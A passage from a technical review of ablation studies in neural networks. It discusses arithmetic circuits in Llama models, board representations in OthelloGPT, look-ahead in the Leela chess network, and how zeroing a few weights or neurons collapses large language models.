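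But a single circle can also be indispensable. Only the circle with period 100 distinguishes the correct sum from an answer that is off by 10, and it gives the correct sum only a small advantage. GPT-J's errors are consistent with this, since 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for $a+b$ explained less of what the model did. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the algorithm could be one of several methods that a model combines.

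### Twenty-eight neurons for four tasks

Feucht and colleagues studied the same Llama model on addition and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It doesn't count around a circle of 12, as one might expect for months. When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The extra 100 makes sense if the model represents numbers as points on circles, because 14 and 114 fall on the same point of any circle whose period divides 100.

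The addition happens mainly in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. Feucht and colleagues first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, then selected the 28 neurons in that layer (0.2% of the total) whose output vectors align most closely with those directions. The selection didn't depend on how much damage removing each neuron does, so ablating these neurons is a fairer test than ablating neurons chosen for that damage.

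| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Every other layer was still working, so the second column of results shows only that 28 neurons are enough for layer 18's share of the addition.

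The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in a cluster fire at regular intervals as the sum increases, and their combined output points to the sum's position on the circle with that period. When the researchers zeroed just the two neurons in the parity (period-2) cluster, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. We would expect this from the first row of the table of leads, since parity supplies most of the lead over a rival that is off by 1.

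### Bottleneck or ensemble?

On the scale of the whole network, the 28 neurons are close to a bottleneck for addition. They are a tiny part of one layer, but zeroing them cuts accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. The bottleneck is not complete, since 24% is still far above chance. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 caused errors mostly when both numbers were large.

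Their ablation table has no run that removes the layer's entire MLP, which would test additivity directly. Removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy by 70 points, and removing all the others lowers it by 8. If removing both groups lowered it by about 79 points, the effects would be additive on this scale. A much larger drop would suggest that the other neurons are partial backups, or that accuracy exaggerates the combined loss.

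Within the group, the neurons form a small ensemble. Neurons in the same MLP layer don't receive each other's outputs, so their outputs add exactly in the residual stream. Any interaction between them must arise in later layers or in the scoring. The two descriptions are compatible because the sum passes through a narrow part of the network, and several clusters within that part each supply some of it.

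This is hard to reconcile with a vote among 3,200 equal and independent heuristics. The 28 neurons would make up less than 1% of the vote, so removing them could reverse most of the answers only if the vote were almost tied for nearly every sum. Near-ties are unlikely, because Llama3-8B still answered correctly after losing 98.5% of the neurons in its later layers. Probably some neurons affect the answer much more than others, or many of the later neurons depend on the earlier ones.

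The second possibility would also fit the neuron that promotes answers from 150 to 180. It is in layer 24, so it may respond to a result that earlier layers have already computed. This is a conjecture, because that neuron's pattern is for subtraction and the two research groups used slightly different versions of the model. Removing the 28 neurons and the later heuristic neurons, separately and then together, would show whether the later neurons depend on the 28.

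### A circuit for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked separately for the neurons whose activations best distinguish the additions that can occur in the units, tens and hundreds places. They then copied those neurons' activations from one sum into another instead of removing the neurons. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the activations of the units neurons from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit of the first answer, giving 573.

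In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units, tens or hundreds neurons produced exactly the intended answer in 51%, 33% and 68.5% of additions, respectively. The rates in Llama 3 70B were about half that, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The swaps also caused some disruption. In the smaller model, swapping the units neurons lowered the original answer's probability by 79 percentage points and raised the intended answer's by 31. Other mixtures of the two sums' digits gained 18 points, so about 30 went to numbers that were not a mixture of the two.

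These circuits are much larger than the others. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. This is largely because the selection method picks neurons that vary with a digit, whether or not the answer depends on them. A circuit's size therefore depends on how researchers look for it as well as on how the model works.

The main experiments used only sums without carries. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put them into 347 + 231. In such cases the model favoured 572 over 582, so the last digit changed but the carry mostly did not transfer. The digit circuits seem to work independently, and some other mechanism must handle carrying. One would expect a serial dependency in that mechanism, since the correct tens digit depends on the units.

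### The same sum in symbols, words and code

All of these experiments except those on dates and times used sums written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether three Llama models use the same heuristic neurons when the sum appears in a word problem or in Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and took those near the top of all three lists. The overlap was greatest when they compared the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as they included less important ones.

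For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and mean-ablating the other late MLP neurons preserved nearly all of the correct answer's relative logit. Multiplication and division required more shared neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Random neurons are a fairly weak baseline, because the shared neurons were selected for being important in every format. A harder test would compare them with neurons that are equally important but in only one format.

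Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different circuit.

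The result shows that the later layers can use these activations whatever the format, but not where the failure began. These neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations may carry over the right answer even if the original mistake was in reading the word problem or the code.

The shared neurons were important in all three formats, but only 30.6% of them received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in each. The sets still overlapped considerably. A neuron that appears to implement one fixed rule in symbolic sums may have a broader role.

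### How the choice of parts and tasks changes the verdict

One neuron can fit several of these accounts. Suppose it fires when the result leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic, Feucht and colleagues would place it in a cluster with period 5, and Baeumel and colleagues would probably see a neuron for the units digit, which must be 3 or 8. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits, although they checked this only informally. Removing the neuron does the same damage whatever researchers call it, so ablation does not show which description is right.

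The result can reverse depending on the size and kind of parts removed. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies small models trained only on modular addition and subtraction, and splits their MLP activations into Fourier components, the regular waves that add up to the whole pattern. Removing a small set of these components lowered accuracy by 0.987 to 0.996 on average, and keeping only that set left accuracy at 0.941 to 1.000. Measured by component, such a model depends on a few indispensable parts. But a component can be spread over many neurons, so removing neurons one at a time could produce a gradual decline in the same model.

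The range of tasks tested matters as much. Someone who removed the 28 neurons and tested only calendar questions might have concluded that they were month neurons, much like the supposed Donkey Kong transistors in the microprocessor. Testing four tasks revealed a shared module, but all four are forms of addition. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?"

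Subtraction seems to use partly different neurons from addition, but estimates of how different vary. Nikankin and colleagues compared pairs of operations and found that, on average, 54% of the neurons important for either operation were important for both. Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for each digit and found an overlap of only 9% to 20% between addition and subtraction. The first group selected neurons by their effect on the answer and the second by their sensitivity to digits, so neither figure directly measures how much of the network the operations share.

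*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation can also coexist in one model. The most plausible current reading of Llama is that a compact module computes much of the sum by combining periodic signals, and that many later neurons help turn the sum into an answer. An ablation curve for such a model could be steep or shallow, depending on whether the experimenter removed layer 18 first.

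## What do ablations show about networks that play board games?

In a board game, the obvious candidate for a world model is the board, whereas arithmetic has no agreed candidate. Researchers know the board's exact state after every move, so they can check whether a network encodes it, whether the network relies on that encoding, and how its play changes when they remove the parts that compute or carry the encoding.

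### The board inside OthelloGPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained OthelloGPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and learned from games of random legal moves. Its input is only the list of moves, so it has to compute which discs have changed colour.

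Researchers test whether a network encodes a fact by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether each square of the Othello board was black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. It got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for a linear probe predicting black or white, and 62% for always guessing a square's most likely state at that point in the game. Part of any such score could come from the list of moves alone, since a disc that never flips keeps its original colour. *How High Is 0.6* (2026) measures how much a probe could predict without working out any flips, and finds that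 the claim that the network has a world model holds most strongly for the player-or-opponent encoding.

The network also uses this encoding. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added that square's "mine" direction to the residual stream and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced errors from 2.72 per position to 0.10. They had to edit several layers, and suggest that information from earlier layers may otherwise survive, or that the network may repair itself as language models do.

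From about move 30, the network often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions in these positions, with 0.11 errors after the edit compared with 1.99 without it, so the network seems to combine the simpler rule with the board representation.

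These findings apply to the version trained on random games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a version trained on championship games. That version can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board.

### Neurons that detect patterns

None of this explains how the network computes the board. In 2024, another group of researchers investigated this, and their best guess was that the network uses many independent heuristics. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one, which marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is usually right, because a disc at A4 often traps the discs beside it. But if A4 was legal because of a different line, B4 and C4 may not have flipped, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

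The same group found neurons in the second half of the network that detect patterns making a move legal, such as two opposing discs in a row with one's own disc at the far end. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and 610 neurons each detected one or more of them almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.99.

Ablating a single one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Ablating one in layer 7 raised the matching move's probability by 15% on average. The layer-7 neurons detect the same kind of pattern as the earlier ones but make the move less likely.

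According to the group, a neuron that pushes down legal moves can improve the network's predictions. The training games were random, so the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. If earlier layers promote one legal move too strongly, the neuron can correct this by lowering that move's probability.

### When contributions oppose each other

Opposing contributions can look like an interaction even when they are exactly additive. Suppose there are ten legal moves, each with a probability of 10%. A neuron in layer 5 adds 1 to the logit of one move, G1, and a neuron in layer 7 subtracts 1 from it, and neither neuron affects the other. The last column shows the increase in cross-entropy, averaged over the ten equally likely next moves.

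| Removed | Change in G1's logit | Probability of G1 | Damage (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Promoting neuron | −1 | 3.9% | 0.035 |
| Suppressing neuron | +1 | 23.2% | 0.059 |
| Both | 0 | 10.0% | 0 |

The two neurons' effects on the logits are additive. The increases in cross-entropy from removing each neuron separately add up to 0.093, but removing both causes no increase. A researcher who saw only the last column would probably infer a serial dependency, although each neuron works without the other.

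The probability column is also misleading, because making a legal move more likely looks like an improvement. Removing the suppressing neuron does this, but it takes the network further from the even spread it learned to produce. An ablation curve that tracked the probability of G1 would rise and then fall if the suppressing neuron were removed first, and do the reverse if the promoting neuron were.

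In the real network, removing an earlier neuron may also weaken the suppression, as removing name movers seems to do in GPT-2 small. If so, the average drop of 1.5% understates how much that neuron normally contributes.

### Removing the rules or replacing them

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended the search to whole layers in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree to each MLP neuron to predict its activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The other neurons may follow longer rules or take part in computations spread across many neurons.

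To test whether the trees describe what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns that make the same square legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with control positions where only the other pattern did. The results below are for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4.

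| Effect of zeroing the matched neurons | Matched pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the move's logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in its probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it kept under 1% of its probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Legal-move accuracy afterwards | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The neurons are fairly specific to their patterns, though the degree depends on the measure. The ratio between the columns is about 10 for near-total losses, 2.7 for logits and 2 for probability. The control damage of 0.68 suggests that many of these neurons also help with other patterns.

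Accuracy hardly changes because a prediction counts as an error only when an illegal move has a higher logit than a legal one. In one example, zeroing the neurons cut a legal move's logit from 8.6 to 4.0, but the highest logit for an illegal move was 2.2.

The damage was much greater when Singh and colleagues removed all the well-explained neurons from several layers. Legal-move accuracy dropped sharply whether they replaced the neurons' outputs with zeros or with averages, especially when the layers included 5 and 6. But accuracy stayed high when they replaced the same neurons with the outputs of their decision trees. This shows that the network needs the information these neurons carry, and that short rules supply most of it.

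A network can abruptly lose its ability to play when researchers remove what look like heuristics. This doesn't refute the prediction of gradual decline, because each step removed a whole layer's worth of these apparent heuristics, and accuracy can drop suddenly once the damage passes a threshold.

### Flips that don't fit simple rules

The evidence for local rules is weaker for flipping discs than for recognising legal moves. In *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, Maar (2025) found neurons that seemed to implement rules such as "flip one disc in this direction, up to C2". He classified neurons by their apparent rules. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied, mean-ablated the rest of the layer, and checked whether the network still updated the same discs.

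Keeping only the rule neurons worked no better than ablating every neuron in the layer, except in later layers, where Maar's method left many neurons in place. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He tested only one family of rules and says his code may have contained a bug. Keeping only the chosen neurons is also a demanding test, because the network may need several other neurons to correct a rule that is sometimes wrong.

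Maar had more success with attention. Many heads attend only to one player's moves. They seem to copy each disc's colour from the board state the network computed at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this process predicted the colours written by the attention layers with 82% accuracy. Singh and colleagues cite this work as evidence of global "flip" circuits that their rules do not cover. The copying mechanism fits that description, since it handles much of the board at once and reuses earlier results, but Maar's account of how MLP neurons decide which discs to flip failed.

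### Which half does an ablation test?

The two accounts of OthelloGPT are compatible. Many fallible rules, together with the copying heads, could compute the board, and pattern neurons in later layers could then use it to determine the legal moves. The network would be using a bag of heuristics both to build a shared world model and to find legal moves from it.

Removing neurons in the early layers tests how the network computes the board, and removing pattern neurons in layers 5 and 6 tests how it turns the board into moves. Neither ablation shows whether the moves depend on a shared representation of the board. To test that, a researcher has to leave the neurons in place, remove the directions in the residual stream that encode the board, and see whether the network can still play.

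Singh and colleagues came close to this when they removed the two directions that encode a square's state at the end of layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 99.4% before the removal, and they concluded that the network has no second linear copy of the board. The way they trained the new probe may partly explain the low accuracy, since Nanda and colleagues got 62% just by guessing each square's most likely state. More importantly, the experiment measured whether a probe could find the board, and Singh and colleagues don't report how well the network played without those directions.

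A result from Maar suggests that such an experiment could be hard to interpret. Just before the last MLP, he removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had added to the residual stream, keeping only the output of layer 0 and of the last attention layer. The network's top choice was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, up from 0.007%. The last attention layer had evidently carried over most of what the last MLP needed. Removing the board directions at one point may therefore do little damage if the information can reach later layers by another route.

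Even if every move depended on the network's encoding of the board, removing that encoding one square at a time would probably lower legal-move accuracy gradually, because the encoding has separate directions for each square. If A4 is legal because B4 and C4 are "theirs" and D4 is "mine", then losing any of those three squares hides the pattern, and losing the other two as well does no further harm, so the dependency is serial. But losing a square on the far side of the board has no effect on A4.

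### Look-ahead in Leela

Many chess networks receive the board as input, so they raise a different question. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether it plays this well by recognising patterns or by considering future moves.

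Leela, the chess network in the study, is a transformer with 15 layers and 360 attention heads. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

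Researchers ran the chess network Leela on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations from that run, one square at a time, into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

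In the best-known ablation, Jenner and colleagues zeroed a single attention weight in head 12 of layer 12, the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Each head in this network has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing this one weight lowered the log odds by over 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%, for example). It typically did far more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

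That looks like a bottleneck in some positions, but in most puzzles the damage was smaller. Replacing the whole head's output lowered the log odds by only around 0.4 on average. Blocking a larger group of connections had a more general effect. Leela has heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would be standing there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while the same ablation at a random square had little effect.

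### Where the look-ahead result holds

How much the layer-12 head matters depends on the type of puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by where the pieces land. In puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's follow-up lands elsewhere, patching this head lowered the log odds by 0.73. In two other types, no single head had much effect. Jenner and colleagues' filtering had favoured the first type. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

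Leela may not look ahead in those two types, or several heads may compensate for one another, which patching one head at a time can't reveal. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, and evidence that Leela weighs alternative lines, but says the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A head that responds to one arrangement of captures could plausibly be part of either.

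Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that look-ahead can work without deciding the move. They identified the move each layer would choose by zeroing the output of everything after it. In 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network played another. When they cut the same single attention weight in these puzzles, the damage again exceeded 1.5 in more than 10% of cases. In a subset where look-ahead was clearly active and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the weight knocked the right move out of first place 29.9% of the time.

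The final answer was already wrong in all these puzzles, so an ablation study that measured accuracy would have found no damage. Late layers were pushing the network away from the correct move. That move still ranked first after the last attention step in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so most of the errors arose in the final MLP. It usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

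As in OthelloGPT, a late layer helps overall, even though it works against the right answer in some cases. The layer-by-layer readings amount to an ablation curve for removing layers from the end. The full network had a tournament rating of 2,268, which fell to 1,670 without the last layer, 1,356 without the last two and 1,117 without the last three. Removing six more lowered the rating by only another 124 points. The steep initial drop may be partly due to disruption, because intermediate results may not yet be in a form that the output stage can use.

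### Single features and changing skill

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained sparse replacements for the layers of a newer Leela network, which split each layer's output into more interpretable features. In one position, the queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, with a bishop protecting the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.75%, which fell to 23.35% when they cut the connections through which three features conveyed the bishop's support.

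A stronger intervention reduced the probability to 0.7%, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the same information is spread across layers. But this intervention subtracted each feature's contribution twice, which reversed the sign of the signal to later layers instead of removing it, so only the smaller drop measures what the network loses without those connections.

Removing a single feature that detects the player's own pawn on g2 had a much larger effect, raising the probability of checkmate to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position. This is only one position, but it shows that a feature opposing the right move can far outweigh several that support it.

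Their measurements over many positions bear more directly on additivity. On average, the sets of features that mattered most for the two leading moves overlapped by only 7%. When the network was confident, removing one feature behind a move changed later features behind the same move by 67% on average, but those behind the rival move by only 2%. The two moves therefore rely on largely separate sets of features. Within each set, the features depend heavily on one another, so the damage from removing several together is unlikely to equal the sum of the damages from removing each alone.

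Which parts matter can also change while the weights stay fixed. Maia-3 is a chess transformer that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as one of its inputs. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads, one at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads that mattered, weighted by the size of their effect, increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers as the rating rose, depending on the forking piece. One shallow head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while deeper heads became more important. A ranking of heads made at one rating could therefore be wrong at another, and the same network could give a different ablation curve.

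## When does removing a few components destroy a whole model?

In the chess network Leela, cutting a single attention weight did serious damage in some puzzles and little in most. Language models contain components whose removal stops them from producing language at all. The ability they lose seems to have little to do with any particular subject, so these collapses may be weaker evidence for something shared and indispensable than their abruptness suggests.

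### One weight and four activations

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one of Llama-7B's nearly seven billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 1,211 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,211 equally likely tokens. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights instead, some larger than this one, left accuracy at 69% and perplexity at 6.1.

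Yu and colleagues call this a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they list. Super weights sit in the down-projection, the last matrix of an MLP, which turns the neurons' activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shifts its predictions towards common function words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the model without its super weight had "the" as its top prediction, at 9%.

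The super weight helps to create what Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already described. When LLaMA2-7B reads a short sentence, each middle layer's output contains about 40,000 activations with a typical size of 0.2. Up to four of them are in the hundreds or thousands. They always appear in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The researchers changed only these activations, at the layer where they first appear:

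| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The last row shows that the massive activations carry almost no information about the input. The model depends on them being roughly their usual size, and zero ablation is destructive because zero is so far from that size.

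The super weight may do more than create massive activations. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the model regained 31%.

### A handful of critical neurons

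In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Zixuan Qin and colleagues looked for such weak points in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted any output coordinate of a weight matrix as a "neuron". They added strong random noise to a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they zeroed the top neuron, the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

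Eighteen of the models needed no more than 13 neurons, and six needed only three. Most of these neurons were in down-projections near the beginning or end of the model. The severity of the collapse varied enormously:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
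| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The last model barely belongs with the others. When the researchers required a hundredfold rise, their search found no such set within 1,000 neurons.

For two smaller models, they also tested every subset of the critical neurons. These are the results for the four in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with perplexity converted to cross-entropy in the last column:

| Critical neurons zeroed | Perplexity | Damage (cross-entropy) |
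|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| All four | 1.6 million | 11.4 |

The sudden jump in damage is just as clear in cross-entropy, so it is not an effect of perplexity's exponential scale, which can make a gradual rise look sudden. The damages from removing each of the four components alone add up to 0.09, less than a hundredth of the damage from removing all four together. No pair has an interaction above 0.04, so a researcher who tested every pair would have found nothing unusual.

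Any one of the four is therefore enough to keep the model working. This makes them redundant, whereas Qin and colleagues suggest that they depend on each other.

### Controls and replications

Removing components at random does far less damage. Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random neurons in the up-projections, which feed the MLP's neurons, and repeated this 100 times. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 20.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 13.5 to 24.7 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B it reached 113, with a standard deviation of 191, so some random sets must have done much more harm than others.

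Those controls come from different matrices than most of the critical neurons. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more closely matched controls in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They selected neurons that were highly active on each of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages. Zeroing 90 of these neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its scores on four benchmarks to zero. Zeroing random neurons from the same kinds of module didn't reproduce the collapse, and neither did zeroing much larger random sets.

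The super-weight result has also held up. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published coordinates in five models, and perplexity exploded in all five. They then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, with no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. This goes further than their evidence, because they chose those weights by size, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor guide to which weights matter. One of these other models was Llama-3.2-1B, and in its instruction-tuned version Qin and colleagues had to disable four neurons before they saw a dramatic effect.

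### Why everything fails at once

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how a massive activation affects the layers after it:

1. An early MLP creates it. In Llama-style models, an MLP multiplies two projections of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the affected coordinates the output is roughly $\lambda (s^\top h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Only a few tokens, chiefly the first, point in that direction.
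2. The residual stream carries it forward. Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so they hardly change it.
3. Normalisation makes the token nearly constant. Each later block first divides the token's vector by its length, and the massive values account for almost all of that length.
4. The token becomes an attention sink, meaning that many heads give it most of their attention whatever the text says. A head's attention weights must add up to 1. Because this token contributes nearly the same vector every time, a head can put its surplus attention there without bringing in unwanted content.
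5. One or a few late blocks write the opposite values and cancel the massive activation before the output.

The third step can be checked with numbers from LLaMA2-7B, where the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose the other 4,094 coordinates all have a size of 0.2. After normalisation, the two large values become about 55 and −32, and the rest shrink to 0.004. If an experimenter zeroes the two large values, the rest become 1.0 instead, more than 200 times larger. Whatever the text is about, every later layer then receives a vector unlike any it received in training, and the attention that used to go to this token has to go to other tokens.

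The chain also explains why such different removals have similar effects. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the early MLP's input switches on the massive activations. That coordinate, a super weight and the activations are successive links in this chain, so removing any one of them breaks it.

It is less certain that Qin and colleagues' critical neurons belong to the same chain. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing these neurons' outputs raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million, while halving the outputs raised it only to 6.1 and reversing their sign only to 26. This result fits the chain well, because a vector's length depends on the squares of its coordinates, so a reversed spike would still dominate the normalisation.

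Other results fit this explanation less well. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations should put the sources of the spikes near the top, yet removing up to 1,000 neurons in this order caused no collapse. Removing normalisation from one layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse, which Qin and colleagues count as evidence against normalisation being the cause. That test is weak because all the other layers still normalised their inputs.

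### Collapse in vision-language models

The connection is much clearer in LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images using a language model fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) asked the model to describe pictures of ten kinds of object and zeroed its most active neurons one by one. Zeroing four neurons in the down-projections was enough to destroy the model, and the four were the same for every kind of object. Two are in the second of the 32 layers and two are in the 31st.

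According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, those are the layers in Llama 2 7B whose MLPs create and cancel the massive activations, which occupy two coordinates. So very probably, two of the four critical neurons create the activations, one for each coordinate, and the other two cancel them.

Lu and colleagues describe two stages, degradation and then collapse. When they removed neurons from another MLP matrix, the gate-projection, a score for how well the model's description matches the picture fell from 31 to 21 over the first four removals, while perplexity stayed about level. They treat scores below 22 as no better than chance, so the model had already stopped describing the pictures before the fifth removal raised perplexity from 2.3 to about 8,600.

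Destroying a second model, InstructBLIP, required removing at least 1,000 neurons, and Lu and colleagues consider it more robust. But they ranked its neurons by a different formula, which also uses gradients. InstructBLIP's language model descends from the original Llama-7B, which can be destroyed by removing a single super weight, so a better ranking might well find a much smaller set of neurons.

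### What a cliff can't tell us

A collapse of this kind shows that the network depends on something, but it can't be a model of the task's domain. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the state of the world must be recoverable from a world model, and no function can recover a changing state from a constant value.

The massive activations aren't necessary for predicting text. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 whose attention heads had their own learned bias terms. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports another change to the architecture that greatly reduces massive activations but leaves the attention sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that held the three largest coordinates fixed throughout GPT-2,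 Pythia and Llama-3-8B, and concludes that these coordinates' causal role depends on the architecture.

### Do unrelated tasks fail at the same point?

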